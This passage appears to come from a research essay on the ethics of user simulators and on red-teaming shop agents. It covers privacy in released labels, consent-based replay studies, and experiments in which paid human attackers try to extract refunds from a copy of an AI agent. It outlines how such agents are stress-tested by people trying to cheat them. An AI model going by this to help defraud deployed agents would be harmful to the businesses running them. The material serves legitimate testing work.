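Live traffic contains private conversations, which limits who can check a forecast. OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and personal details before its study and published only aggregate results. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) plans to release labels and conversation identifiers for WildChat without the text, so anyone with the public dataset can check the work. This wouldn't work for a shop's own logs, because nobody else has the conversations, but the shop could let an outside auditor score a sample on its premises and publish the counts.

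Simulators built from logs also pose a privacy risk, since a RealUserSim profile quotes the person's own messages and may include an inferred age or income. Removing the quotations protects privacy but probably makes the simulation less realistic. In the travel conversations, where 41% of the profiles had no quotations left, the simulated writing style matched the original 17.0% of the time. In business and finance, where 24% had none left, it matched 30.0% of the time, although the different subject may explain part of the gap.

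Asking for consent also protects people, but it removes most of the misuse from the data. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), programmers choose one of their own recorded sessions for a coding agent to replay with a simulated version of themselves. The consent form lists what the researchers keep, such as the person's first message and a short summary of earlier events, and limits the use of this data to analysing the study. Someone who has tried to cheat a shop is unlikely to sign such a form, so data on real cheats will come mostly from records that companies already keep to prevent fraud. A company that wants to build simulators from these records should tell its customers and restrict who can read the originals.

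Human attackers should work on a copy of the agent, with invented customers and no real money, so that a successful attack harms nobody. They need clear permission, a list of forbidden targets and the right to stop, especially if the goals involve disturbing material. A company could get more realistic data by deliberately leaving a weakness in its live agent and counting how many customers exploit it, but this would tempt people into fraud without telling them about the test and expose others to the same flaw.

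An experiment can reproduce some of the incentives that a real cheat faces. Participants could keep part of any refund they obtain from a copy of the deployed agent and lose part of a starting payment whenever it catches them. They could also choose whether to attack at all and when to give up. Contests with no penalty for failed attempts don't measure these choices well. Participants would still risk far less than a closed account or a criminal charge, and they would know that the company had agreed to let them try.
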